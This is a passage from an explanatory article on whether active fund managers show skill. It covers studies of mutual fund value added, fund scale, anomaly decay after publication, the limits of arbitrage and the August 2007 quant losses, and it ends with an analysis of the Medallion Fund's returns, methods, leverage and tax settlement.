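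Berk and van Binsbergen studied 5,974 active American funds from January 1977 to March 2011, including funds that held foreign shares. They compared each fund with the mix of Vanguard index funds that best matched its returns. The average fund added $270,000 a month, or $3.2 million a year, in year-2000 dollars. This average gives more weight to funds that lasted longer. Weighting every fund equally lowers it to $140,000 a month, because bad funds tend to close early.

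Investors got almost none of this money. The net alpha on all the money in the funds was −0.01 percentage points a month, which is indistinguishable from zero and close to what Berk and Green's model predicts.

To test for persistence, Berk and van Binsbergen ranked funds by their average value added divided by its standard error, sorted them into ten groups, and followed the groups for three to ten years. They re-estimated each fund's benchmark in the later period so that errors in the first estimate would not carry over. The top group then added roughly $2 million per fund per month. It beat the bottom group in 54% to 62% of months, depending on how long they followed the funds. If monthly results are independent and follow a bell curve, that means beating it in about 64% to 85% of years.

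Differences in value added seem to last far longer than differences in returns, though the evidence is weaker at the longest horizons. If managers had no skill, the top group would have done this well against the bottom group about 9% of the time over nine years and 6% over ten.

Investors also seem to recognise good managers. Berk and van Binsbergen found that ranking funds by their current total fees predicted later value added better than past value added did. Gross alpha explained only 5% of the variation in value added between funds.

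### A few large funds

Value added was very unevenly distributed across funds. The median fund lost $20,000 a month, and only 43% of funds had positive estimated value added. The best 1% each added at least $7.8 million a month, and together they accounted for more than half of the equally weighted average. Luck as well as skill surely contributed to some of those funds' results.

Berk and van Binsbergen reply that skilled managers control most of the money. The average can easily be positive while the median is negative if investors give the best managers the most to invest.

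Barras, Gagliardini and Scaillet (2022), in *Skill, Scale, and Value Creation in the Mutual Fund Industry*, argue instead that luck makes the typical fund look worse than it is. Estimates of value added are more spread out than the true values because they include luck. If most funds truly add a little, bad luck will push many of their estimates below zero, while good luck will push fewer above zero because fewer funds truly lose value. In data on American share funds from 1975 to 2019, removing the estimated effect of luck raised the proportion of funds with positive value added from 48% to 60%. Average value added was $1.9 million a year.

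Barras and colleagues also estimated first-dollar alpha separately for each fund. It averaged 3.0% a year, was positive for 83% of funds and exceeded 8.9% for the top 5%. The 83% is close to Berk and Green's 80%, although Berk and Green based their estimate on investors' behaviour rather than funds' returns. But the 3.0% average is less than half of Berk and Green's. Any first-dollar figure is also an extrapolation, since no real fund is that small.

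More than half of the funds that subtracted value appear to have had skilled managers with too much money to invest. Funds also added more value as they aged, averaging $5.4 million a year over the last tenth of each fund's life. The better managers were adding far more by then, but only about half of what Barras and colleagues calculate they could have added at the ideal fund size.

### Whether size reduces returns

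Berk and Green's explanation depends on returns falling as funds grow, which is hard to show. Comparing large funds with small ones does not settle it, because better managers tend to run larger funds, and their skill may hide the harm that size does. Comparing a fund with itself over time avoids that problem, but a lucky year makes a fund larger, and its lower returns in the ordinary year that follows then look like a result of its growth.

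Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2015), in *Scale and Skill in Active Management*, devised a method that avoids both biases and applied it to 3,126 American funds from 1979 to 2011. Larger size was still associated with lower returns, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The evidence was much clearer that all funds did worse as the industry grew. By their estimate, the average fund's skill rose from 0.24 to 0.42 percentage points of alpha a month over the period, but greater competition among funds kept performance from improving.

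Adams, Hayunga and Mansi (2022), in *Scale and Performance in Active Management are Not Negatively Related*, attributed the industry result to faulty data in 168 of 332,516 observations, most of them from 2000. Pástor, Stambaugh and colleagues (2022), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Active Management*, replied that returns fall with both fund size and industry size, even after discarding the most extreme 25% of returns. They also warned that removing influential observations from only one side biases the estimate.

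Other researchers have looked for changes in fund size that have little to do with skill. Reuter and Zitzewitz used star ratings from the research firm Morningstar. A fund just above the cut-off for an extra star attracts much more money than a nearly identical fund just below it, but they found that the extra money had no significant effect on later returns. McLemore studied fund mergers and found that acquiring funds did worse after they grew.

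The conflicting results may come from averaging funds that differ. Barras and colleagues estimate that an extra $100 million lowers gross alpha by about 0.2 points a year on average, twice the rate in the Ash and Birch example, but the effect varies widely from fund to fund. The drop is largest for managers with the best ideas, perhaps because large mispricings are most common among shares of small companies, which are expensive to trade in large amounts. The funds that add the most value tend to have fairly good ideas that still work when a lot of money is invested in them.

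Spais and Kourogenis (2025), in *Scale Constrains on Value Creation in the Mutual fund industry*, reach a similar conclusion from 2,331 American funds between 1993 and 2022. They reshuffled the funds' monthly returns and growth rates to simulate a world in which lucky funds still grow but size does not affect later returns. Skilled managers added less value in reality than in the simulation, but unskilled managers did about equally badly in both.

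Greater size probably reduces a fund's returns, but not by the same amount everywhere. Even if a single fund's size mattered little, the growth of the whole industry could drive net alpha to zero, because rival funds often compete for the same opportunities.

### The choice of benchmark

Berk and van Binsbergen's benchmark, a set of Vanguard funds, is easier to beat than the ones Carhart used. Portfolios that follow Carhart's size, value and momentum patterns would have beaten the Vanguard funds by 0.22, 0.35 and 0.70 percentage points a month, respectively. A fund that mechanically held cheap shares in 1980 could therefore get credit for skill.

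Berk and van Binsbergen argue that a fund deserves credit for returns from small-company or value strategies if it used them before investors could buy them through an index fund. Vanguard did not offer index funds of small-company or value shares until the early 1990s, and managers who found these strategies earlier knew something that most investors did not. Carhart's benchmark portfolios also ignore trading costs, which are high for momentum strategies. Using his benchmarks lowers the average value added only slightly, from $270,000 to $250,000 a month.

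The benchmark is also generous to active funds because Berk and van Binsbergen measure Vanguard's returns after fees and the active funds' returns before fees. Even a fund that copied an index would therefore seem to add value. They count this apparent gain as payment for spreading investors' money across many shares, a useful service that has little to do with outwitting other traders. Adding Vanguard's fees back to its returns lowers average value added by about 40%.

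It also weakens the evidence of persistence. The top group still beats the bottom group significantly often over three, four, seven and eight years, but not over five, six, nine or ten. Some of the original persistence may have come from large funds staying large, because a small benchmark error multiplied by billions of dollars becomes a large, steady sum.

Marketing makes fund size weaker evidence of skill. Roussanov, Ruan and Wei estimate that marketing matters nearly as much as performance and fees in determining a fund's size. Berk and van Binsbergen answer that advertising cannot create value added by itself, because an unskilled manager's fees still come from the investors. Value added can therefore still measure skill, but a large fund may owe much of its size to marketing.

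### What a net alpha of zero implies

A manager with no skill who charges 1% should have a net alpha of −1% or worse. A fund whose true net alpha is zero must therefore be earning back its fee, which takes some skill. As Ash and Birch show, we cannot tell how much skill from the return alone.

In practice, many funds trail their benchmarks after fees. The money in Berk and van Binsbergen's sample earned about 0.7 percentage points a year less than Carhart's benchmarks after fees, and Barras and colleagues find negative net alphas at 63% of funds. Investors may overestimate their managers, or find it too much trouble to look for a cheaper fund. Large institutions can spend more on the search, and Gerakos, Linnainmaa and Morse found that these institutions' managers beat benchmarks by 0.42 percentage points a year after fees.

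Even the favourable estimates suggest only a modest advantage on the money funds actually manage. The average dollar in Berk and van Binsbergen's sample earned a gross alpha of about 0.8% a year. But net alpha can be zero however skilled the manager is. If Ash's manager had a first-dollar alpha of 10% instead of 4%, investors would still earn nothing extra, while the fund would grow to $25 billion and add $250 million of value a year. The manager's greater skill would show in the fund's size or fees, not in investors' returns.

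All of this assumes that managers accept whatever money investors offer. A fund that turns money away can keep its percentage returns high for as long as its ideas work. This is one reason the Medallion fund, which is closed to outsiders, has a record so unlike that of any mutual fund.

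## How competition removes trading opportunities

Even a fund that stays small can lose its advantage when other traders find the same idea. Suppose shares in an invented company, Hazel Foods, cost $50 each, and an analyst concludes from public shipping records that they are worth $54. Suppose also, for simplicity, that every 100,000 shares an investor buys raise the price by $1, and that the buyer pays the final price for the whole order. The analyst's most profitable order is 200,000 shares at $52, which makes $400,000 once Hazel reports its earnings and the price reaches $54. Buying 300,000 would push the price to $53 and cut the profit to $300,000.

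The sellers lose what the analyst gains. Some sell because they need cash or for other reasons unrelated to Hazel's prospects, and others are dealers who buy and sell all day for a small margin.

A second analyst with the same idea finds the price already at $52. The best trade now is to buy 100,000 shares at $53, for a profit of $100,000, and a third analyst could earn only $25,000. Other traders may notice the rising price, guess that someone has good news, and buy without doing any research, which leaves even less profit for the later analysts. If the research costs $150,000, only the first analyst makes money from it, which is why some firms compete on speed.

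### Why prices cannot reveal everything

If the price had been $54 all along, the first analyst would have earned nothing either, and would have had no reason to study shipping records. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, turned this observation into a model. Traders choose between a safe asset and a risky one, whose return is

*u* = θ + ε.

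Any trader can learn θ by paying a research cost *c*, but there is no way to learn ε. Traders who don't pay have to infer θ from the price alone, and they can't do this exactly because the supply of the asset also varies at random. A high price may mean that researchers have found good news or only that few people are selling.

As more traders pay for research, the price follows θ more closely. Each researcher then gains less, partly because everyone else learns more from the price for free and partly because more researchers share the gains. Traders keep switching until paying and not paying are equally attractive. Under Grossman and Stiglitz's assumptions, which include bell-curve returns and a fixed degree of risk aversion *a*, this happens when

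Var(*u* | price) / Var(*u* | θ) = e^(2*ac*).

The left side is the ratio of the variance faced by someone who knows only the price to the variance faced by someone who has done the research. If *ac* is 0.05, the ratio is about 1.105, so relying on the price means about 10% more variance. If research cost nothing, the ratio would be 1 and the price would reveal everything researchers know.

If research costs anything, prices cannot keep reflecting everything it reveals. Each researcher would do better to stop paying for research and infer the findings from the price. But if they all stopped, the price would contain no information, and research would be profitable again. Markets therefore settle at what Grossman and Stiglitz call "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", in which prices contain just enough error for trading profits to cover the cost of research.

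In this model, more random trading makes research more profitable, which attracts more researchers until the price is as informative as before. The amount of random trading therefore affects the number of researchers but not the accuracy of prices.

### The reward for a much better researcher

Every trader in the model is identical and can buy the same θ for the same *c*, so no researcher ends up better off than anyone else. Real researchers differ, so the condition applies to the marginal researcher, for whom the work is only just worth its cost. Similarly, the price of wheat must cover costs on the worst land in use, but that doesn't determine how much the owner of the best land earns.

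Suppose that the first two analysts have pushed Hazel's price to $53, and that a better analyst works out from public documents that Hazel is about to lose its largest customer. The shares are worth only $45. The better analyst can sell them short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later at a lower price. If selling moves the price as much as buying does, the best trade is 400,000 shares at $49, for a profit of $1.6 million. Competition between the first two analysts increased this profit by pushing the price further in the wrong direction.

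In Grossman and Stiglitz's terms, the better analyst has predicted part of ε. Their model assumes that no one can do this, so it cannot show how much of the remaining uncertainty a more capable trader could remove. It explains why research must earn some reward, but it sets no upper limit on the reward for being much better at research than anyone else.

### The cost of finding a good manager

Most investors hire a manager to do the research, and finding a competent one also takes work. *Efficiently Inefficient Markets for Assets and Asset Management* (Gârleanu and Pedersen, 2018) adds this search cost to the model. Managers decide whether to pay for information about an asset. Investors decide whether to pay to find and vet an informed manager. A third group, the "noise allocators", gives money to managers chosen at random.

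Investors will search for an informed manager only if they expect to recover the cost of searching, so informed managers must beat the market even after fees. Uninformed managers trail the market after fees, and the average manager's result depends on how much money comes from noise allocators, who pick managers at random. In Berk and Green's model, by contrast, every manager's expected net alpha is zero. The cost of searching also helps explain why large institutions get better results than households, since they can spread it over far more money.

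In Gârleanu and Pedersen's model, if searching for a good manager becomes cheap, prices approach full efficiency even when research stays expensive. Investors gather in a few large funds, which spread the cost of research over many clients and charge lower fees. Gârleanu and Pedersen estimate that the inefficiency remaining in practice is about 6%, meaning that an asset's value is roughly 6% more uncertain to someone who knows only its price than to an informed manager. But all the informed managers in the model buy the same information, so this figure measures the gap between prices and what good managers already know, not how much a more skilled manager could improve on them.

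### What happens after publication

Academic journals make it possible to observe the effects of competition among traders. Finance researchers have described hundreds of patterns in share returns, such as momentum, and the date of each paper shows roughly when other traders could learn about the pattern. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 such patterns from 80 studies. For each pattern, they simulated buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and shorting the fifth with the lowest.

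"Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?" (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) compared the profits from trading on published patterns in stock returns over three periods: the years covered by the study that first reported each pattern, the gap before publication (nearly five years on average), and the years after publication. If a pattern were a fluke in the original data, the profit should vanish after those data end. If the profit were a fair reward for taking risk, publication should make no difference, because investors would still dislike the risk. If it came from wrong prices, it should shrink once traders read about the pattern.

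In the original data, the average pattern earned 0.58% a month. Compared with that figure, it earned 26% less between the end of the data and publication, and 58% less after publication. Flukes can explain at most a 26% fall, since some traders probably read early drafts and used the patterns before publication. Trading by people who learned of the patterns from the published papers therefore explains the rest, a fall of at least 32% of the original profit.

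Other changes suggest that traders were responding to publication. Trading in the relevant shares increased afterwards, and short sellers bet more heavily against those with poor prospects. More profit remained where the shares were risky to hold or expensive to trade. Returns took time to decline and were lowest in the third and fourth years after publication. The fall after publication was still 53% when McLean and Pontiff compared each pattern with the average of all the patterns in the same month, so a general decline in such profits over the years does not fully explain it.

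Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, complicate this explanation. They generated about 29,000 ratios from company accounts, with no theory about which should matter, and kept those that had predicted returns with a t-statistic above 2. After the original sample periods, trading on these ratios was 51% as profitable as it had been during them, compared with 53% for published patterns. Publication can't directly explain the decline in profits from ratios that nobody had published. It may have had an indirect effect, though, because many of the best ratios measured the same things as published patterns, such as how fast a company was investing or issuing shares.

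The decline also varies by country. *Anomalies across the globe* (Jacobs and Müller, 2017) studied 231 patterns in 39 stock markets and found a reliable fall in returns after publication only in the United States. Traders everywhere could read the same journals, so the decline probably also required traders with the money and cheap market access to act on what they read. As *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) points out, changes in risk, trading costs and chance can also make returns fall, so a decline alone does not prove that a strategy has become crowded.

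### Whether the patterns were real

Some researchers suspect that most of these patterns never existed, because thousands of people searching the same data will find many coincidences. According to Alpha Architect's *Factors are global respectable and repeatable*, pessimistic studies could reproduce only 35% of the published patterns, but Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen put the figure at 82%. In *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (2023), they sort the patterns into 13 themes and find that most also work in new data from 93 countries, which would not happen if the patterns were coincidences in American data.

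Newer patterns seem less reliable. *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, from the investment firm CFM, finds that for each later year of publication, the drop in a pattern's Sharpe ratio after the original sample period is 5 percentage points larger. Overfitting, or tuning a rule to accidents in past data, also helps predict the drop.

A pattern can be real and still be worthless to a trader today. Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, examined about 200 patterns from a public dataset in which Chen and Zimmermann had reproduced nearly all the published ones. They split the results by date and by company size. The median pattern earned the following monthly return before trading costs:

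| Period | All companies | Without the smallest companies |
|---|---|---|
| Through 2005 | 0.48% | 0.26% |
| From 2006 | 0.19% | 0.07% |

The right-hand column covers roughly the 3,000 largest companies, which make up 90% of the market's value. Since 2006, the t-statistics of the patterns among these companies have varied barely more than they would by luck alone. The most profitable pattern earned 0.66% a month, but after adjusting for luck, Chen and Welch expect it to earn only 0.06%. Trading costs would remove most or all of that. Chen and Velikov found that, across all companies, the average pattern since 2006 has lost 0.01% a month after costs.

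Chen and Welch accept that the patterns were "true discoveries" and conclude that investors have since traded them away. This is compatible with the results of Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen, because they asked whether the patterns existed, not whether a large fund could still profit from them. Chen and Welch tested simple portfolios that follow one published pattern at a time and change their holdings once a month. They did not test private data or machine-learning methods that combine many patterns, and they note that such combinations seem to restore some of the returns.

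### Why wrong prices can last

Traders may be unable to correct a price even when they know it is wrong. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) gives the example of two contracts for delivery of the same German government bonds, one trading in London at 240,000 marks and the other in Frankfurt at 245,000. A trader buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and deposits 6,500 marks with the exchanges as security. If both prices move to 242,500, the trader gains 2,500 marks on each contract.

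But suppose the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000. The trader must immediately pay the exchange another 5,000 marks. The prices still have to meet by the delivery date, so the trade is now more attractive, but a trader without the cash has to close it at a loss.

Professional traders mostly use other people's money and keep their methods secret so that rivals can't copy them. Their investors therefore have little to judge them by except recent returns. After a loss, investors cannot tell whether the trader is incompetent or the mispricing has widened, which would raise the trade's expected return. They may reasonably withdraw their money.

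Shleifer and Vishny's numerical example shows the effect on prices. An asset is truly worth $100 million, but pessimistic investors value it at $70 million. Specialist funds invest $20 million, which lifts the price to $90 million. The pessimism then deepens by another $10 million. If the funds could keep $20 million invested, the price would fall to $80 million. But they have lost money, and their investors withdraw another 20 cents for every dollar lost. This leaves the funds with $16.4 million invested, and the price falls to $76.4 million. The funds are therefore selling at a price from which a buyer would gain 31% when the asset recovers its full value, compared with 11% at $90 million.

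Funds with loyal investors or their own money can wait for the recovery. Shleifer and Vishny therefore expect established funds to earn more over the long run than new ones, even if both understand prices equally well. Some of a firm's advantage over its rivals may come from secure funding.

### The losses of August 2007

A version of this happened to quantitative funds, which use statistical models to choose their trades, in the second week of August 2007. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) studied it by simulating a simple strategy that buys the shares that did worst the day before and shorts those that did best. The strategy profits when those price moves reverse.

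The strategy's average daily return before trading costs fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.44% in 2000 and 0.13% in the first eight months of 2007. Khandani and Lo attribute the decline to more competition, better technology and calmer markets, among other causes. To keep up their returns, funds borrowed more to make larger bets with the same capital.

From 7 to 9 August, the simulated strategy lost 6.85%, about 7.6 times the typical size of a three-day swing in 2006. A fund following it with $4 of purchases and $4 of short sales for every dollar of its own money would have lost about 27%. On 10 August the strategy gained 5.92%, which nearly made up for the week's losses, but funds that had reduced their positions missed much of the recovery. Among real funds, newspapers reported that a Renaissance fund for outside investors had lost 8.7% in the month so far, a Highbridge fund 18% and a Goldman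 Sachs fund more than 30% in a week.

Khandani and Lo think that one or more large funds had to sell quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgages. The sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and the purchases to close short positions raised the prices of shares that those funds had shorted. The other funds lost money and cut their own positions, which spread the losses further.

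In a second paper with the same main title, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades and found signs that the selling had begun in July. They concluded that firms which normally take the other side of such trades began pulling back on 8 August. They call the explanation speculative because they had no access to the funds' own records. But the rapid rebound supports it, since bad news about the companies would have changed their prices for longer.

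If that is right, many of the most sophisticated firms were making similar trades. Competition tends to lead to this because firms with similar data and training find many of the same patterns. Their similar returns would then be weak evidence of what a trader with different ideas could earn.

The episode also shows that large pricing errors do not always leave room for skill. Someone who adopted Khandani and Lo's simple strategy on the evening of 9 August would have made as much the next day, before costs, as the strategy made in about 45 average days that year. Doing so required spare money and the willingness to risk it more than new insight into share prices.

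### Whether the game gets shallower

Shiller (2015), in *What is the financial singularity, and will it ever happen?*, considers whether computers and clever analysts could eventually reduce alpha to zero for every strategy. Shiller doubts it, because many investors still trade on hunches and popular stories. Such trading may not keep prices wrong, though, because in Grossman and Stiglitz's model more of it attracts more researchers. A better guide to the room for superior skill is whether past professionals left much for more capable researchers to find.

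Professional investors seem to have left many trading opportunities unexploited. When Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann searched for profitable patterns using only data from 1963 to 1980, their strongest results included patterns that academics would not publish for decades. The returns to these patterns did not decline on average from 1981 to 2004. Yet Jensen had already found in 1968 that the average mutual fund had an alpha of about zero before expenses. Someone in 1980 who took the fund records as proof that professionals were close to the best possible performance would probably have been wrong.

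The profits available in 1980 were smaller than these returns, because trading was expensive and predictions worked less well for large companies. But a trader with today's methods would probably still have had a large advantage over the professionals of the time. Using the same patterns today, that trader would earn little, because the patterns' returns after 2004 averaged only 40% of their level before 1981 and have almost disappeared for large companies.

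Competition has therefore raised the standard needed to outperform. It may also have left less room for superior skill, if each round of discoveries leaves smaller pricing errors for the next. The decline of old patterns doesn't show whether this has happened, because they would decline whether or not better researchers could still find new ones. The near-zero returns since 2006 show that today's professionals have used up the patterns academics published, but the history since 1980 is a reason to doubt that they have found all the others.

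A firm that relies on one discovery should expect its advantage to shrink as rivals make the same discovery. To keep outperforming, it needs new discoveries or a way to keep the old ones secret. Shiller makes a similar point about the investor Warren Buffett. He suggests that a computer program might now be able to copy Buffett's past choices, but that Buffett's real skill may be knowing when to abandon one method and devise another.

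## The Medallion Fund

Renaissance Technologies appears to have both kept its old discoveries secret and gone on making new ones. Its founder, the mathematician Jim Simons, worked on breaking Soviet codes and then ran a university mathematics department before leaving academia in 1978 to trade. Oster and Burton (2024), in *The ‘Quant King’ who shook the world of hedge funds*, describe how he first bet on commodities by judging supply and demand. He found this gut-wrenching and asked mathematicians he knew to look for statistical patterns in prices instead. The Medallion Fund grew out of that work and began trading in 1988.

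### The record from 1988 to 2018

Renaissance doesn't publish Medallion's results. Most of the public figures come from *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), a book by the journalist Gregory Zuckerman that lists the fund's return for every year from 1988 to 2018. Bradford Cornell, a finance professor, analysed the same figures that year in a short paper, *Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?*. Averaged over four stretches of years, Zuckerman's figures are:

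| Years | Average yearly return before fees | After fees | Size of fund | Total trading profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–93 | 42% | 29% | $20 million to $122 million | $0.15 billion |
| 1994–2001 | 62% | 45% | $276 million to $3.8 billion | $6.8 billion |
| 2002–09 | 81% | 43% | about $5 billion | $34 billion |
| 2010–18 | 72% | 38% | about $10 billion | $64 billion |

Over all 31 years, the average annual return is 66% before fees and 39% after. The gap is wide because Medallion charges 5% of the money invested plus a share of the profits, which began at 20% and reached 44% in 2002. In 2018, for example, the fund made 76.4% before fees. The 5% charge reduced that to 71.4%, and investors kept 56% of the remainder, or 40%.

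Simons stopped accepting new money from clients in 1993 and removed the last outside investors in 2005. Since then, Renaissance's staff have paid most of these fees to their own firm. Rekenthaler (2017) remarks in *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* that the employees are in effect taxing themselves. The return before fees is therefore a better measure of what the fund earns from the market than the return after fees.

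Medallion never lost money in a calendar year before fees, but its investors did once, in 1989, when the 5% charge turned a 1% gain into a loss of about 4%. The fund then concentrated on shorter-term trades and made more than 50% after fees in 1990. Its lowest return in any later year was 31.5% before fees, in 1997. Zuckerman reports that Medallion lost about a fifth of its value within days during the August 2007 crisis among quantitative funds, though it finished that year up 137% before fees.

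A rising stock market can't explain the record. Cornell found that Medallion's beta was negative, meaning that the fund tended to do better when shares did worse. It made 128% before fees in 2000 and 152% in 2008, both years when the market fell. By Jensen's method, a negative beta makes a fund's alpha larger than its return above the risk-free rate.

### The $400 million that nobody made

Cornell calculated that $100 invested in Medallion at the start of 1988 would have grown to $398.7 million by the end of 2018 (Whyte, 2020, *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims*). The same $100 in the American stock market would have become $1,910.

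No investor could have earned this much. The calculation leaves out fees, which would have reduced the final sum to about $2 million. It also assumes that investors could leave their profits in the fund, but Renaissance has paid most of them out to keep the fund from growing. If the $20 million that Medallion held in 1988 had compounded at the same rate, it would have reached about $80 trillion, which is roughly the value of all the world's listed shares in 2018 and far too much for a strategy that works on $10 billion.

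Medallion's total profit in dollars is less spectacular but more meaningful. By Zuckerman's figures, the fund made about $104 billion from trading, and it averaged $7 billion a year from 2010 to 2018. The best 1% of the mutual funds that Berk and van Binsbergen studied each added at least $94 million a year. Medallion's average was more than fifty times that minimum, even after adjusting for inflation.

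Cornell also compared Medallion with an imaginary investor who always knew whether shares or government debt would do better over the coming month, and held the better one. That investor would have turned $100 into $331,288, a return of about 30% a year. Medallion's return before fees was more than twice as high. The fund can earn more, even while being wrong almost half the time, because it makes millions of trades in thousands of assets with a great deal of borrowed money. The imaginary investor makes only 372 decisions in 31 years, all about the same two assets, and never borrows.

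### Later years, and whether to believe the figures

Information about the years since 2018 is less complete. Oster and Burton give an average of almost 40% after fees for 1988 to 2023, which implies that the five years after Zuckerman's table were about as good as the earlier ones. Opalesque's *More hedge funds report market beating returns in 2020* (2021) reports a gain of 76% for 2020, citing one of the fund's investors. Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Tech and Two Sigma lead 2024 quant gains* reports 30% for 2024, on about $12 billion, citing a LinkedIn post by Zuckerman. It is unclear whether either figure is before or after fees. The 2024 gain would be slightly poor if it is after fees, but worse than in any year from 1990 to 2018 if it is before fees. There seems to be no public figure for 2025.

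Outsiders can't audit the fund's figures, and published accounts conflict. Rekenthaler gave the fund's size as $3.5 billion and its 2016 return after fees as 25%, but Zuckerman's table lists $9.5 billion and 35.6%.

Still, there is independent evidence of profits on roughly this scale. Simons said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, studied the firm after Bernard Madoff's celebrated fund was exposed as a fraud in 2008, and found nothing. In 2014 a US Senate subcommittee that had obtained documents from Renaissance's banks counted about $34 billion of Medallion income from a single type of contract. Renaissance's executives later agreed to pay billions of dollars in tax on such income, which they would be unlikely to do if the profits were invented.

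### Luck

The test for a single fund works easily here. Medallion's yearly returns before fees averaged about 63 points above the risk-free rate, and their standard deviation was 31.7 points. The t-statistic is therefore

63 / (31.7 / √31) ≈ 11.

The best of Jensen's funds reached only 2.03, and even in a search through thousands of funds the threshold is about 4. If yearly returns follow a bell curve, luck would produce a value of 11 less than once in a hundred billion funds.

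Returns don't follow a bell curve exactly, so a cruder test is also useful. Medallion beat the risk-free rate in 30 of the 31 years, all but 1989. If an unskilled fund has an even chance of doing so each year, its chance of matching that record is about 1 in 67 million. Among 10,000 such funds, the chance that at least one would match it is about 1 in 6,700.

Choosing Medallion at an early date and counting only its later returns avoids the bias of testing a fund because it is already known to have succeeded. By 1993 Medallion had done well enough for Simons to turn away new money. In each of the following 25 years, it made more than 31% before fees. The reported gains for 2020 and 2024 also came after Zuckerman's book had made the fund famous.

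Kenneth French, whose work with Fama had found little skill among mutual funds, commented on Cornell's paper. He told Whyte that Renaissance's people appear to be "just better than the rest of us".

### What is known of the method

Medallion holds thousands of long and short positions at once, most of them for days or at most a week or two. Researchers look for statistical signals, patterns in past prices and other data that have tended to precede a price movement. As a hypothetical example, shares that fall late on a Friday without any news might recover slightly by Tuesday. A single signal is nearly useless on its own, but a forecast can combine many.

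CFA Institute's *Book Review* (2020) describes how Renaissance began in the early 1980s by collecting price data from original paper records, and later built a system that recalculates its preferred portfolio several times an hour. According to Zuckerman, the firm put its signals into one shared trading model instead of letting separate teams run their own. With a shared model, if one signal favours buying 1,000 shares of a company and another favours selling 800, the fund can buy 200 and avoid paying to trade the rest. A better estimate of trading costs also improves every trade in the fund.

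The main danger of this approach is mistaking coincidences for real patterns. Simons hired scientists partly to guard against this. Harvard's *Renaissance Technologies* quotes him as valuing them less for their mathematics than for their reluctance to trust a winning strategy "that might be a mere statistical fluke".

### Being right 50.75% of the time

Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive of Renaissance, allegedly told a friend that Medallion was right on 50.75% of its trades, and that "you can make billions that way". "Right" could mean several things, but if every trade wins or loses $1 and the results are independent, each trade has an expected profit of 1.5 cents, because 0.5075 − 0.4925 = 0.015.

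Over *n* bets, the expected profit is 0.015*n* dollars. The typical swing due to luck is about √*n* dollars, which grows more slowly:

| Bets | Expected profit | Typical swing | Chance of ending ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 cents | $1 | 50.75% |
| 10,000 | $150 | $100 | about 93% |
| 40,000 | $600 | $200 | over 99.8% |
| 1,000,000 | $15,000 | $1,000 | practically certain |

The economist Richard Grinold published a general version of this in 1989, known as the fundamental law of active management:

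information ratio = correlation of forecast with outcome × √(number of independent bets a year).

For even bets, the correlation is the chance of being right minus the chance of being wrong, so Mercer's edge corresponds to a correlation of 0.015. With 10,000 independent bets a year, the information ratio is 0.015 × 100 = 1.5. A stock-picker who makes thirty independent bets a year would need a correlation of 0.27 to reach the same ratio, which means being right about 64% of the time.

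The law also gives a rough estimate of how many independent bets Medallion makes. For a fund with no exposure to the market, cash is the natural benchmark, so the information ratio is nearly the same as the Sharpe ratio. Medallion's Sharpe ratio before fees was about 2 over the full 31 years, and more than 6 from 2010 to 2018, when its results were much steadier. At a correlation of 0.015, a ratio of 2 requires about 18,000 independent bets a year, and a ratio of 6.6 requires about 190,000. Both are far below the millions of trades Mercer mentioned, probably because many trades are parts of the same bet. For example, shares in two oil companies tend to rise and fall together, and a computer may split one purchase into hundreds of small orders.

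With an edge this small, trading costs determine whether the fund makes a profit. Suppose that a $10,000 position gains or loses 1%. Someone who is right 50.75% of the time expects to make $1.50 on it, so if buying and selling cost $2, they would lose money on average. Campbell Harvey, a finance professor who also advised Cornell, told Whyte that the fund's execution "must be stellar". A rival who found the same signals but paid slightly more per trade would conclude that they were worthless.

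### Leverage and the tax dispute

Medallion also borrows heavily. For years it did so through contracts called basket options, which the Senate subcommittee examined in 2014:

1. Renaissance paid Deutsche Bank or Barclays a premium for an option on a basket of securities.
2. The bank supplied most of the money and legally owned the basket, while Renaissance's computers decided what the basket should buy and sell.
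3. More than a year later, Renaissance exercised the option and collected the basket's profit. If the basket had lost more than the premium, the bank would have borne the rest of the loss.

An investor with an ordinary brokerage account in the United States can buy about $2 of shares for each dollar of their own money. The basket options allowed up to $20. Zuckerman puts Medallion's usual figure at $12.50, compared with about $7 for its competitors.

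The options also reduced the investors' tax. The securities in a basket were often sold within days, and American law taxes such short-term gains at a high rate. Renaissance argued that its gain came from an option held for more than a year, so the lower long-term rate applied. This treatment cut the investors' rate by as much as 20 percentage points. The tax authorities disagreed, and in 2021 current and former executives settled by agreeing to pay as much as $7 billion in back taxes, interest and penalties, according to Fox Business' *James Simons, Robert Mercer, others at Renaissance*. Simons agreed to pay another $670 million. The Irish Times' *Executives at hedge fund Renaissance to pay $7bn in back taxes* reports that the dispute concerned trades between 2005 and 2015.

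Zuckerman's figures for Medallion's returns are from before the investors paid tax, so tax treatment doesn't explain the returns, though it did affect how much the investors kept. The settlement came to about a tenth of the fund's trading profits in the disputed years.

Leverage accounts for much of Medallion's returns. A fund with $12.50 of positions per dollar of capital needs to earn only about 5 or 6 cents a year on each dollar of positions, before borrowing costs, to return 66% or 72% on its capital. A competitor with equally good forecasts and $7 of positions per dollar of capital would make a little over half as much. Percentage returns therefore exaggerate how much better Medallion is at forecasting.

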